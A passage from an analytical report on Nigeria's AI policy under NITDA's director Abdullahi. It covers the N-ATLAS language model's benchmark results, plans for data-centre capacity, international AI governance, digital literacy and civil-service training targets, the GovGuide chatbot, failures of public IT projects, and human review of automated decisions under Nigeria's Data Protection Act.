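Independent tests are more informative. *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025), an article by members of the Hugging Face community, compared N-ATLAS with Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B on seven kinds of task, including translation, mathematics and reading comprehension. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about official population and health statistics. The table gives average task scores from the first test and the percentage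 of correct answers about Nigeria from the second.

| Language | Llama-3 8B, tasks | N-ATLAS, tasks | N-ATLAS, tasks, with worked examples | N-ATLAS, Nigerian statistics | GPT-5.6, Nigerian statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.8 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 15% | 28% |
| Hausa | 28.9 | 44.1 | 54.6 | 12% | 29% |
| Igbo | 27.7 | 38.7 | 49.3 | 6% | 31% |
| Yoruba | 24.4 | 38.4 | 47.9 | 8% | 22% |

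Fine-tuning put N-ATLAS 11 to 15 points ahead of Llama in the three Nigerian languages, though the gain depends on the task. With worked examples in the prompt, it sorted Hausa news by topic almost as well as English news (80.5 against 85.0). In Yoruba reading comprehension it scored only 39.4, against 81.2 in English, on a test where guessing would score about 25.

It improved knowledge much less. Afolabi and colleagues designed their test to distinguish a model that can't understand Yoruba from one that doesn't know the answer in any language. They asked eight models matching questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States in English and four Nigerian languages. In English, the models averaged 20% on Nigeria and about 50% on the other two countries. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered scores on the Nigerian questions by only 9 points, and letting the models answer in English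 hardly helped, so they mostly failed because they didn't know the facts.

That supports Abdullahi's account of the problem, but not all of his solution. GPT-5.6, an American model, beat N-ATLAS in every language, so a Nigerian who only wants a correct figure should use GPT-5.6, and should still check the answer. N-ATLAS did well for its size, averaging 9.2% across the Nigerian languages, the same as Qwen3, a Chinese model almost 30 times larger. But these are small differences on 100 questions, and 81 of the Nigerian answers came from a single survey report.

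The evidence for his argument is stronger in speech recognition. Ogun built a speech-recognition model for five Nigerian language varieties, trained mostly on Nigerian recordings plus a large set of standard English. Its error rates were 24% in Hausa, 34% in Igbo and 40% in Yoruba. Whisper Large, OpenAI's much bigger model, had error rates above 100% in all three, which is possible because a system can add words that nobody said. A model from Meta came within about a percentage point of Ogun's in Hausa, so not all foreign models do this badly. Ogun also started from a foreign pre-trained model and did not test the speech models in N-ATLAS.

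### Who uses it

Awarri's lead engineer said in TechCabal's *The FG released an AI model for Nigerian languages* that the first release was "literally geared towards developers". One early user, the Lagos education company Lena, was building the speech models into an app that works offline. A small local model has an advantage over GPT-5.6 here, regardless of how the two models score, because a rural school may have no reliable internet connection.

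Use of the model seems to have stayed low. Its Hugging Face page has shown 259 downloads in a month, not counting copies obtained elsewhere, and 18 small applications on the site use it. *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026), a paper on Hausa and the Beninese language Fongbe, cites NCAIR's Hausa speech model.

In May 2026 the government introduced GovGuide Nigeria, an assistant that helps people use public services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. African Arguments' *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* names GovGuide's builders as the company Publica AI, the ministry, NCAIR and Meta. The article does not mention N-ATLAS, although that model covers the same four languages and GovGuide would be an obvious use for it.

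### Where the computing would come from

Awarri relied on Amazon's and Google's clouds because few Nigerian data centres could house the racks of graphics processors that train large models. Its lead engineer defended the choice, saying Nigeria would fall further behind if it waited for infrastructure before building software.

The National Cloud Infrastructure Strategy is supposed to change this with private money. Abdullahi said in Nairobi that the government would require companies to handle certain data and transactions, such as some financial transactions, in Nigeria. Banks and others would then have to buy local capacity, so investors could build data centres knowing they would have paying customers. Operators could use gas, renewables or private supply contracts and would not have to depend on the national grid. A separate National Sovereign Cloud Initiative would supply computing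 for Nigerian AI applications.

The plan makes sense for data centres in general, but it may not produce the kind that AI developers need. A rule about bank records creates demand for secure storage and ordinary processing, not for graphics processors. NITDA's local content guidelines have encouraged companies to keep data in Nigeria since 2016, yet nine years later the government's own contractor still had to rent foreign machines. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. The sovereign cloud could provide computing power for AI directly, but allAfrica's account of his remarks gives no size, budget or opening date for it.

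A Nigerian data centre would also contain imported chips. Nigeria can keep using the copy of Llama it has, but N-ATLAS would still depend on Meta to release a better one, and Meta would set the terms. Abdullahi's answer is to work with foreign companies. He said in February 2026 that they are welcome, but "they must understand our local nuances".

Whether that amounts to sovereignty depends on the contracts. African Arguments recommends that public contracts give the government a right to inspect the AI systems it buys, and that ministries employ people who can test them. NITDA could make such terms a condition of approving government AI purchases. This would be cheaper than a data centre and might give the government more control.

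### A seat where rules are made

Abdullahi's best-known statement on international rules is his keynote for Nigeria Fintech Week in October 2024, which Emmanuel Edet, NITDA's director for standards and regulation, read for him. According to Akintaro (2024), in *Why Africa must be fully involved in AI regulation*, Abdullahi argued that rules from the United States, China and Europe reflect local priorities, and that Lagos and Nairobi have different problems from Silicon Valley. He called for alliances among countries of the Global South, and said that countries that build their own AI can contribute more to global standards.

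A UN advisory body sampled seven international AI governance initiatives and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none. Akintaro describes this finding too broadly, saying that only seven countries were involved in governing AI.

At GITEX Africa in Morocco in 2025, Abdullahi set a more ambitious goal, saying that Africa had missed three industrial revolutions, "but this fourth one, we must lead it", as CoinGeek reported. He was on a panel with OpenAI's head of Africa, and warned that AI systems will not represent Africa's diversity if their training data doesn't. Leading would be hard for Africa because it has 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity, and his later appeals were more practical. In October 2025 he told a Lagos audience that fragmented policy could stall AI in Africa, according to ThisDay's *Africa Must Harness Data, ComputingPower to Develop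 AI, Says NITDA DG* (2025).

NITDA's September 2026 call for common African rules follows from this. The headline of Idowu's report presents it as a way to attract technology investment. A cloud company that could meet one set of rules in several countries would have a larger market for each data centre. Common rules would also help the shared African cloud Abdullahi wants, because a Nigerian hospital could hardly keep records in Kenya if the two countries' laws conflicted.

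Later that month he gave a keynote at a side event on technology and social business during the UN General Assembly's opening weeks. "Access must mean agency, not just consumption," he said, according to Ajasa. He meant that people should be able to understand AI systems, shape them and get value from them, as well as use them. He listed four pillars of Nigeria's approach: "Connect, Skill, Compute, and Create".

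Much of that year's debate at the UN was about how fast AI should be developed. *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) reports that President Trump wanted faster development, Brazil and Spain urged restraint, and the heads of several AI companies told the Security Council that they were willing to slow down. In his reported remarks, Abdullahi took no side on speed and made no specific request, such as for a vote in a standards body or a duty on developers to test their models in African languages. Other governments could more easily accept a specific request, or at least refuse it openly.

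### What Nigeria has joined

Nigeria is more involved in making international AI rules than most African countries. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, at a British summit that Tijani attended, and joined the Seoul declaration six months later. Both declarations are non-binding. The UN sample included both, so Nigeria is not one of the 118 countries left out.

Nigeria also signed the first of them five months before Tijani announced a Nigerian language model, so a country evidently doesn't need its own AI to be invited. But it may need people who understand the technology well enough to argue over a draft, and building models is one way to train such people.

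In July 2026 Nigeria joined Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Togo and the GSMA, the mobile operators' industry association, in launching ATLAS Umoja AI. Whitehead (2026) reported in *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI* that the initiative is meant to extend Nigeria's language-model template across the continent. Nnamani (2026), in *FG, partners unveil pan-African AI platform to promote indigenous languages*, says it covers African languages, cultures and indigenous knowledge. The initiative pools effort as Abdullahi has asked, though it sets no rules. It could help the other four countries avoid some of Nigeria's mistakes, starting with the 1,000-user cap.

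### Closed databases and free voices

The Nigerian government holds some of the missing African data. Afolabi and colleagues extended their test to all 54 African countries, using their best-performing model and questions in English. The model correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% of those about politics, but only 26% of those about statistics. Governments collect most of the figures that models lack. Publishing more of them in Nigerian languages, and in formats that software can easily read, would cost much less than training a model.

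It would also help foreign developers, which is in tension with Abdullahi's objection to exporting raw data. But if the aim is to serve Nigerians better, it matters little whether the model that gives a nurse the right vaccination rate was built in Lagos or California.

*Government data silos threaten Nigeria's AI ambitions* (Eleanya, 2026) reports that eight major government agencies hold some of the country's most valuable data on citizens and share little of it. Combining these databases could improve public services and give developers better training material, but a leak would then expose far more about each person. The government's plan to classify its data is a sensible first step, because officials have to know which records are sensitive before they share any.

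Abiola complains about data that Nigerians themselves give away. In the October 2026 essay that allAfrica republished, he points out that foreign companies and foundations are collecting Nigerian speech to improve their models. Local hubs sign the release forms, and the recordings become the funder's asset. The speakers even pay for the mobile data to send their recordings.

By Abdullahi's definition, that is consumption without agency, since the speakers get no share of the value. But he objects to raw-data exports because of what the country loses, and a Nigerian company could treat speakers the same way. N-ATLAS was trained only on data that was "either publicly available or government-approved", according to its terms of use, but that doesn't settle whether the 3MTT fellows who recorded their voices agreed to commercial use or received anything for it. Awarri and the ministry control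 the commercial licences, so they could set aside part of any fees for those speakers.

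## Skills, digital literacy and responsible use

In his September 2026 keynote at the UN, Abdullahi said the promise was that "AI can put expertise within the reach of every Nigerian", not that every Nigerian would become an AI expert. His example, as Ajasa reported it, was a farmer with little access to expert guidance who could use an AI assistant to interpret weather patterns, understand the soil, diagnose crop problems and find buyers.

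Some of these tasks are riskier than others. A farmer finds out within days whether a forecast was right, and can compare a suggested price with what the neighbours got, but a wrong diagnosis of a crop disease could ruin a season's harvest before anyone noticed. Farmers don't need to know how a language model works, but they do need to know that its answers can sound certain and still be wrong, and when to ask somebody else. So Abdullahi's idea still depends on a good deal of teaching.

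### Who is supposed to learn what

Abdullahi wants to train three groups. NITDA's Digital Literacy for All (DL4ALL) programme teaches basic digital skills to the general public. 3MTT trains technical workers, who would build and maintain tools like the farmer's assistant. The third group is civil servants, who need training because they will use AI to handle other people's applications, records and complaints.

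According to Buza and Taha, the ministry launched 3MTT in November 2023 to teach three million Nigerians skills such as data analysis, machine learning and AI deployment. *Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, CCIE*, an official biography that Japan's development agency, JICA, published for a conference, says he "led" the programme. This overstates his role, though he has promoted the programme.

The results of both programmes are much harder to establish, because the biography gives no figures for enrolment, completion or technical employment. It lists more than 648 IT centres across the country, but that number doesn't show how much they are used. Abdullahi named both programmes as key interventions in a speech in Kano in November 2026, again without reported figures for their results. Some 3MTT fellows did useful work for Nigerian AI by recording speech for N-ATLAS, but this meant reading sentences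 into a phone, which is not a technical job.

The most useful evidence would compare the share of 3MTT graduates in technical work a year later with the share among similar applicants who did not get a place. Without that comparison, a high employment rate could just mean that the programme picked people who would have found jobs anyway.

Abdullahi recognises that training alone won't create jobs. In Kano he said NITDA was working with JICA and Nigeria's sovereign investment authority to set up six funds for start-ups. In an interview at the same event, reported in ThisDay's *Nigerian Youth Must Lead Global Tech Space, Says NITDA DG* (2026), he called for investment in education, mentorship and platforms where young innovators can build and grow their products.

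### What 95% digital literacy would take

The government aims for 95% digital literacy among the general public by 2030, a target Abdullahi restated in Kano, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). In March 2024 he presented a plan to reach an interim target of 70% by 2027, according to Nairametrics' *NITDA unveils SRAP to push Nigeria's digital literacy to 70% by 2027* (2024).

Neither announcement, as reported, included a current literacy rate, so the required pace depends on the assumed starting point. The most favorable assumption is that Nigeria will reach 70% by the end of 2027, which would leave three years to gain another 25 percentage points. In a population of roughly 240 million, that is 60 million people, or 20 million a year. If the target covers only the about 140 million people aged 15 and over, the required pace is nearly 12 million a year.

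A lower starting point makes the task much harder. If half the population were digitally literate at the end of 2026, the country would need to raise that share by 45 percentage points in four years. That would mean 27 million more digitally literate people a year, or about 74,000 a day, and population growth would raise both numbers.

3MTT could contribute very little to this, even if it met its target of three million people. They are 1.25% of the population, and most people who sign up for a machine learning course can presumably use a computer already. Nearly all of the progress would have to come from DL4ALL and the schools. Abdullahi said that the government was adding digital skills to formal education from kindergarten to university. That is probably the best long-term policy of these, but a child who started kindergarten at four in 2026 would be only eight in 2030, and the policy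 would not reach people who left school long ago, such as the farmer in his example.

The definition of digital literacy matters as much as the pace of progress. Almost anyone with a smartphone could pass a test that asked them to send a message, but far fewer could recognise a cloned voice in an investment advert. Abdullahi's own standard seems closer to the harder test. In Kano he said that digital transformation must go beyond internet access and smartphones, and that technology should help traders and other businesses cut costs and reach more customers. If NITDA measured literacy that way, 95% would be a remarkable result for any country.

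### Training the civil service

NITDA is working with the Office of the Head of the Civil Service to train officials in digital literacy and AI. Abdullahi mentioned this work in his speech to the International Civil Service Conference in May 2026, which Aristotle Onumo, NITDA's director for stakeholder management and partnerships, delivered for him.

The scale of this training is also uncertain. *AI Revolution*, in Technology Times, the outlet that published Riliwan (2025), puts the target of NITDA's literacy drive at 700,000 civil servants. Nairametrics reported that a separate government bureau planned to train 500,000 public servants. The two plans may well cover many of the same people, so their targets can't simply be added together.

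Channels TV's *AI Will Not Replace People Completely, Says FG* reported that NITDA had ensured AI training for "all public workers". This is almost certainly a mistake. Oluka's (2026) fuller account, *Inuwa Calls for Responsible AI Adoption*, reported that the training that had already begun was for NITDA's own staff, and that the work with the rest of the civil service was separate.

The speech also addressed the fear that AI will take public servants' jobs. According to the speech, "the jobs of people who refuse to upskill themselves may eventually be affected", while those who retrain will benefit. At NITDA, employees who used to handle paper files have become "AI assistants" and "AI administrators". It is good that the agency kept them on, but the argument treats job loss as a matter of individual willingness. A clerk who retrains can still lose their job if the office needs three people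 where it used to need ten. The reports don't give the number of clerks who changed jobs or describe their new work.

### What he means by responsible adoption

Abdullahi's speeches contain four fairly consistent ideas about responsible AI adoption, though he has no single definition of it. The most important is that a person must answer for what an AI system does. "You must not take away human monitoring and accountability", Onumo told the civil service conference on Abdullahi's behalf. He added that public bodies must take responsibility for AI failures, and that every ministry and agency should have an internal policy on what AI may be used for. ITEdgeNews' *NITDA Calls for Ethical, Skills-Driven AI Adoption in Public Service* has the same passages in slightly different words, so the exact phrasing is not reliable evidence of how Abdullahi thinks.

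Emmanuel Edet delivered Abdullahi's speech to AI Summit Nigeria 2026 on his behalf. According to Hassan's account for NITDA, Abdullahi said in the speech that without public trust "AI adoption will be stalled", and that without transparency citizens will lose confidence in the systems meant to serve them.

This is true of services that people can refuse. If nobody trusts the farmer's assistant, nobody will use it. But loan applicants can't choose how a lender calculates their credit scores, and lenders can adopt a scoring system whether or not the public trusts it. The need for public trust gives lenders little reason to behave well, so these cases need rules.

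The fourth idea, continuing review, is in his own words. At GITEX Africa in April 2025, Abdullahi advised leaders to assume that the AI they are using is "the worst AI system you will ever use". After warning about bias and invented answers, he concluded that this should make people put the right guardrails in place, although people usually mean the remark as a promise that the technology will improve. His advice also implies that an organisation should check its guardrails again whenever it gets a more capable system, because a rule written for a tool that drafts letters may be inadequate for one that also sends them.

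He summed up the same approach as "augmentation" rather than automation, with people and computers working together.

### NITDA as a test case

The civil service speech described NITDA as a testing ground for AI before wider use in government. Visitors now drop documents at the agency's gate. An AI system scans them, sends each one to the responsible officer by keyword and subject, and reports officers who miss the reply deadline.

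Routing letters is a sensible first use of AI, since a letter that goes to the wrong desk does little harm and an officer can send it on. The system also makes officials more accountable, because they can no longer set a file aside unnoticed. But NITDA has more technical staff than most public bodies, and the system may not work in an office where few people can correct its mistakes.

The agency's AI Transformation Roadmap, the 18-month plan of March 2025, goes much further, proposing generative AI for first drafts of regulations and "agentic AI" to coordinate work between departments, according to African Arguments. Abdullahi told a workshop in Lagos that training AI tools on decades of existing law would help officials avoid duplication and write more precise rules when drafting regulations, and that AI should be a "thought partner", as reported in People and Power's *NITDA DG Unveils AI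 Transformation Roadmap* (2025).

An AI model might well find contradictions between guidelines faster than a lawyer would. But an official may approve a fluent draft without checking whether the law it cites exists. Disclosing which regulations were first drafted by AI would be an easy way to apply Abdullahi's own principle of transparency.

The May 2026 speech, given fourteen months into the Roadmap, instead described a three-year "AI Transformation Plan". As reported, it included no update on the targets for processing time and staff use of AI. NITDA may have extended the Roadmap or started a second plan. Other ministries can benefit from a testing ground only if they can see the results.

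### GovGuide and the problem of wrong advice

The government's closest equivalent to the farmer's assistant is GovGuide, its voice and text chatbot for public services. In the ministry's (FMCIDE) launch statement, Meta's head of public policy credits the Nigerian company Publica AI with building it using Meta's Llama models, though TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026) says Meta built it.

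She also said that GovGuide would help rural users and people with low literacy. The voice function should help people who can't read well, but they still need a connected device and enough data because the chatbot is available through the web, according to the launch statement. Abdullahi said in Kano that the government plans to extend fibre-optic cable to all 774 local government areas, but until it does, the people GovGuide would help most will often struggle to reach it.

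GovGuide provides information and doesn't decide who gets a service, so it is much less dangerous than an automated welfare system, but it can still do harm. A woman who travels half a day to a passport office with the wrong documents because of a chatbot's answer loses a day's income. According to the launch statement, GovGuide will provide information on "all government services", but the statement doesn't include how often the answers are right or who must correct them. Under Abdullahi's principle, a named official should be responsible for correcting them.

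### Projects that pass and then fail

NITDA's strongest existing tool is its power to clear public IT projects, including those that use AI. In May 2025, Abdullahi said that 56% of public IT projects had failed, and the agency named poor compliance with its clearance guidelines as a major reason (Akintaro, 2025, *Why 56% of IT projects by Nigerian government institutions fail*).

He gave a worse figure in 2026, at the Nigerian Bar Association's annual conference. The Guardian Nigeria's *Why 62% of govt's IT projects often fail to meet expectations* (2026) quotes him as saying that NITDA received 1,092 proposals between July 2023 and July 2026 and cleared 1,056 of them. He said more than 62% of "those projects" failed to meet the expectations of the institutions that ordered them.

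He seems to have meant the cleared projects, and if so, poor compliance can't be the main explanation. NITDA approved nearly 97% of the proposals it received, and most of the projects it later checked still disappointed. Clearance may have improved some projects or made them cheaper, but it evidently did not identify the ones that would work. Only 326 of more than 1,300 public bodies submitted any proposals. Some of the others had no projects to submit, and some may have ignored the rule.

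The rise from 56% to 62% doesn't prove that things got worse, because Abdullahi gave no period or sample for the earlier figure. More than half of the three-year period came before the revised guidelines of February 2025. The projects include IT of every kind, so the failure rate for AI projects could be higher or lower.

His diagnosis is convincing. Contractors write the proposals, ministries use them to ask for money, and the same contractors then do the work, so they design projects for their own profit. Oladokun and Aliyu, writing for NITDA, report that he also blamed a taste for the latest technology and a failure to design systems before building them. All of this could easily happen with AI, which is fashionable and which few officials can evaluate. His remedy is to separate design, implementation and quality assurance, and to require contractors to hold a licence and employ certified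 staff for these stages.

In line with Abdullahi's interest in training, the head of the Bureau of Public Procurement wanted the government's own IT staff to have better skills so that contractors could not outsmart them. The Auditor General promised to audit the new policy's performance once it was in operation, which would be a better test than NITDA's own assessment.

NITDA also says that clearance saves money, though a lower price is of little use if the system doesn't work. The size of the saving is also unclear. Oluka (2026), in *NITDA Saves FG ₦319bn in 2025 after Reviewing ₦1.5tn IT Projects*, attributes ₦319 billion in savings to 2025 alone. Oladokun and Aliyu put the total since 2018 at over ₦300 billion, and Abdullahi's biography gives ₦312 billion. These figures look like one running total reported at different times, in which case the saving in 2025 was far smaller than ₦319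 billion.

### A warning about public chatbots

In October 2026 NITDA's computer emergency team warned organisations and their employees on X not to enter personal, classified or confidential information into public AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot (Nnamani, 2026, *NITDA warns workers against feeding sensitive data into public AI tools*). It said providers may store the material or train models on it, and the organisation may lose control of it (何, 2026, *防機密外洩 奈及利亞監管機構籲勿將敏感資料輸入公眾AI工具*). NITDA advised people to use only officially approved tools for official work and to remove identifying details before entering data.

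This is good practical advice, and a better lesson in digital literacy than much of what a computer course teaches. But an official with forty letters to summarise and no approved tool will be tempted to use ChatGPT. The warning will work best in ministries that have written an AI policy, as Abdullahi asked in May, and that also give their staff a safe tool.

### When human review is empty

Glory Chidera Madueke, writing in African Arguments in September 2026, raises a harder problem for Abdullahi's principle that a human must remain accountable. Section 37 of the Data Protection Act gives people a right against automated decisions only where a decision rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, but an organisation that relies on one must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

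Madueke thinks this is an excellent right that often fails in practice. She quotes the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's 2024 annual report, which found that many organisations seem to disregard the requirement to involve a real human, a practice "quite notorious in credit scoring". The Commission also strongly suspected that many people had been refused benefits without learning the real reason.

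Suppose a lender's software rejects a trader's loan application and an employee clicks "confirm". If the employee sees only a score, without reasons, and has no authority to overrule it, the review adds nothing, though the lender can still say that a human made the decision. Madueke argues that a reviewer needs enough information to understand how the system reached its result and to find the cause of an error. Suppliers may refuse to provide this for commercial or security reasons. The trader also can't ask for a review if she doesn't know that software was involved.

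The data regulator's advice to the civil service only partly deals with this. Its representative, speaking at the same conference as Onumo, warned against using AI for final decisions on welfare or on civil servants' employment, according to NDPC's *Balancing Efficiency and Ethics*. An agency could technically comply by having an official sign whatever the software recommended.

NITDA's measures would help in part. Training could teach officials to question a result, and clearance could make suppliers explain their systems before a ministry buys them. An internal AI policy could name the person responsible. Citizens would still not know when a public body has used AI in their case, or who would hear an appeal when the government runs the system. Madueke suggests that Nigeria could adapt Britain's standard for publishing records of the algorithms that public bodies use, and Canada's compulsory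 impact assessments. NITDA already collects details of the larger AI projects for clearance, so it could publish a basic register fairly cheaply, leaving out sensitive security information.

A simple way to detect whether human review is only a formality would be to count how often reviewers change the result. If a lender's staff reviewed 10,000 automated refusals and overturned three, either the software was very accurate or the staff weren't checking carefully. An auditor could check a sample to find out which.

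Clearance doesn't apply to private lenders, though, and the Commission found the worst abuse among them. The Digital Economy Bill would let NITDA order audits of their systems, but for now the job falls mainly to the Commission. In June 2026, the Commission announced that it planned to review the Data Protection Act in response to AI and other new technologies. That review would be a good opportunity to specify what a human reviewer must be able to see and have the power to change.
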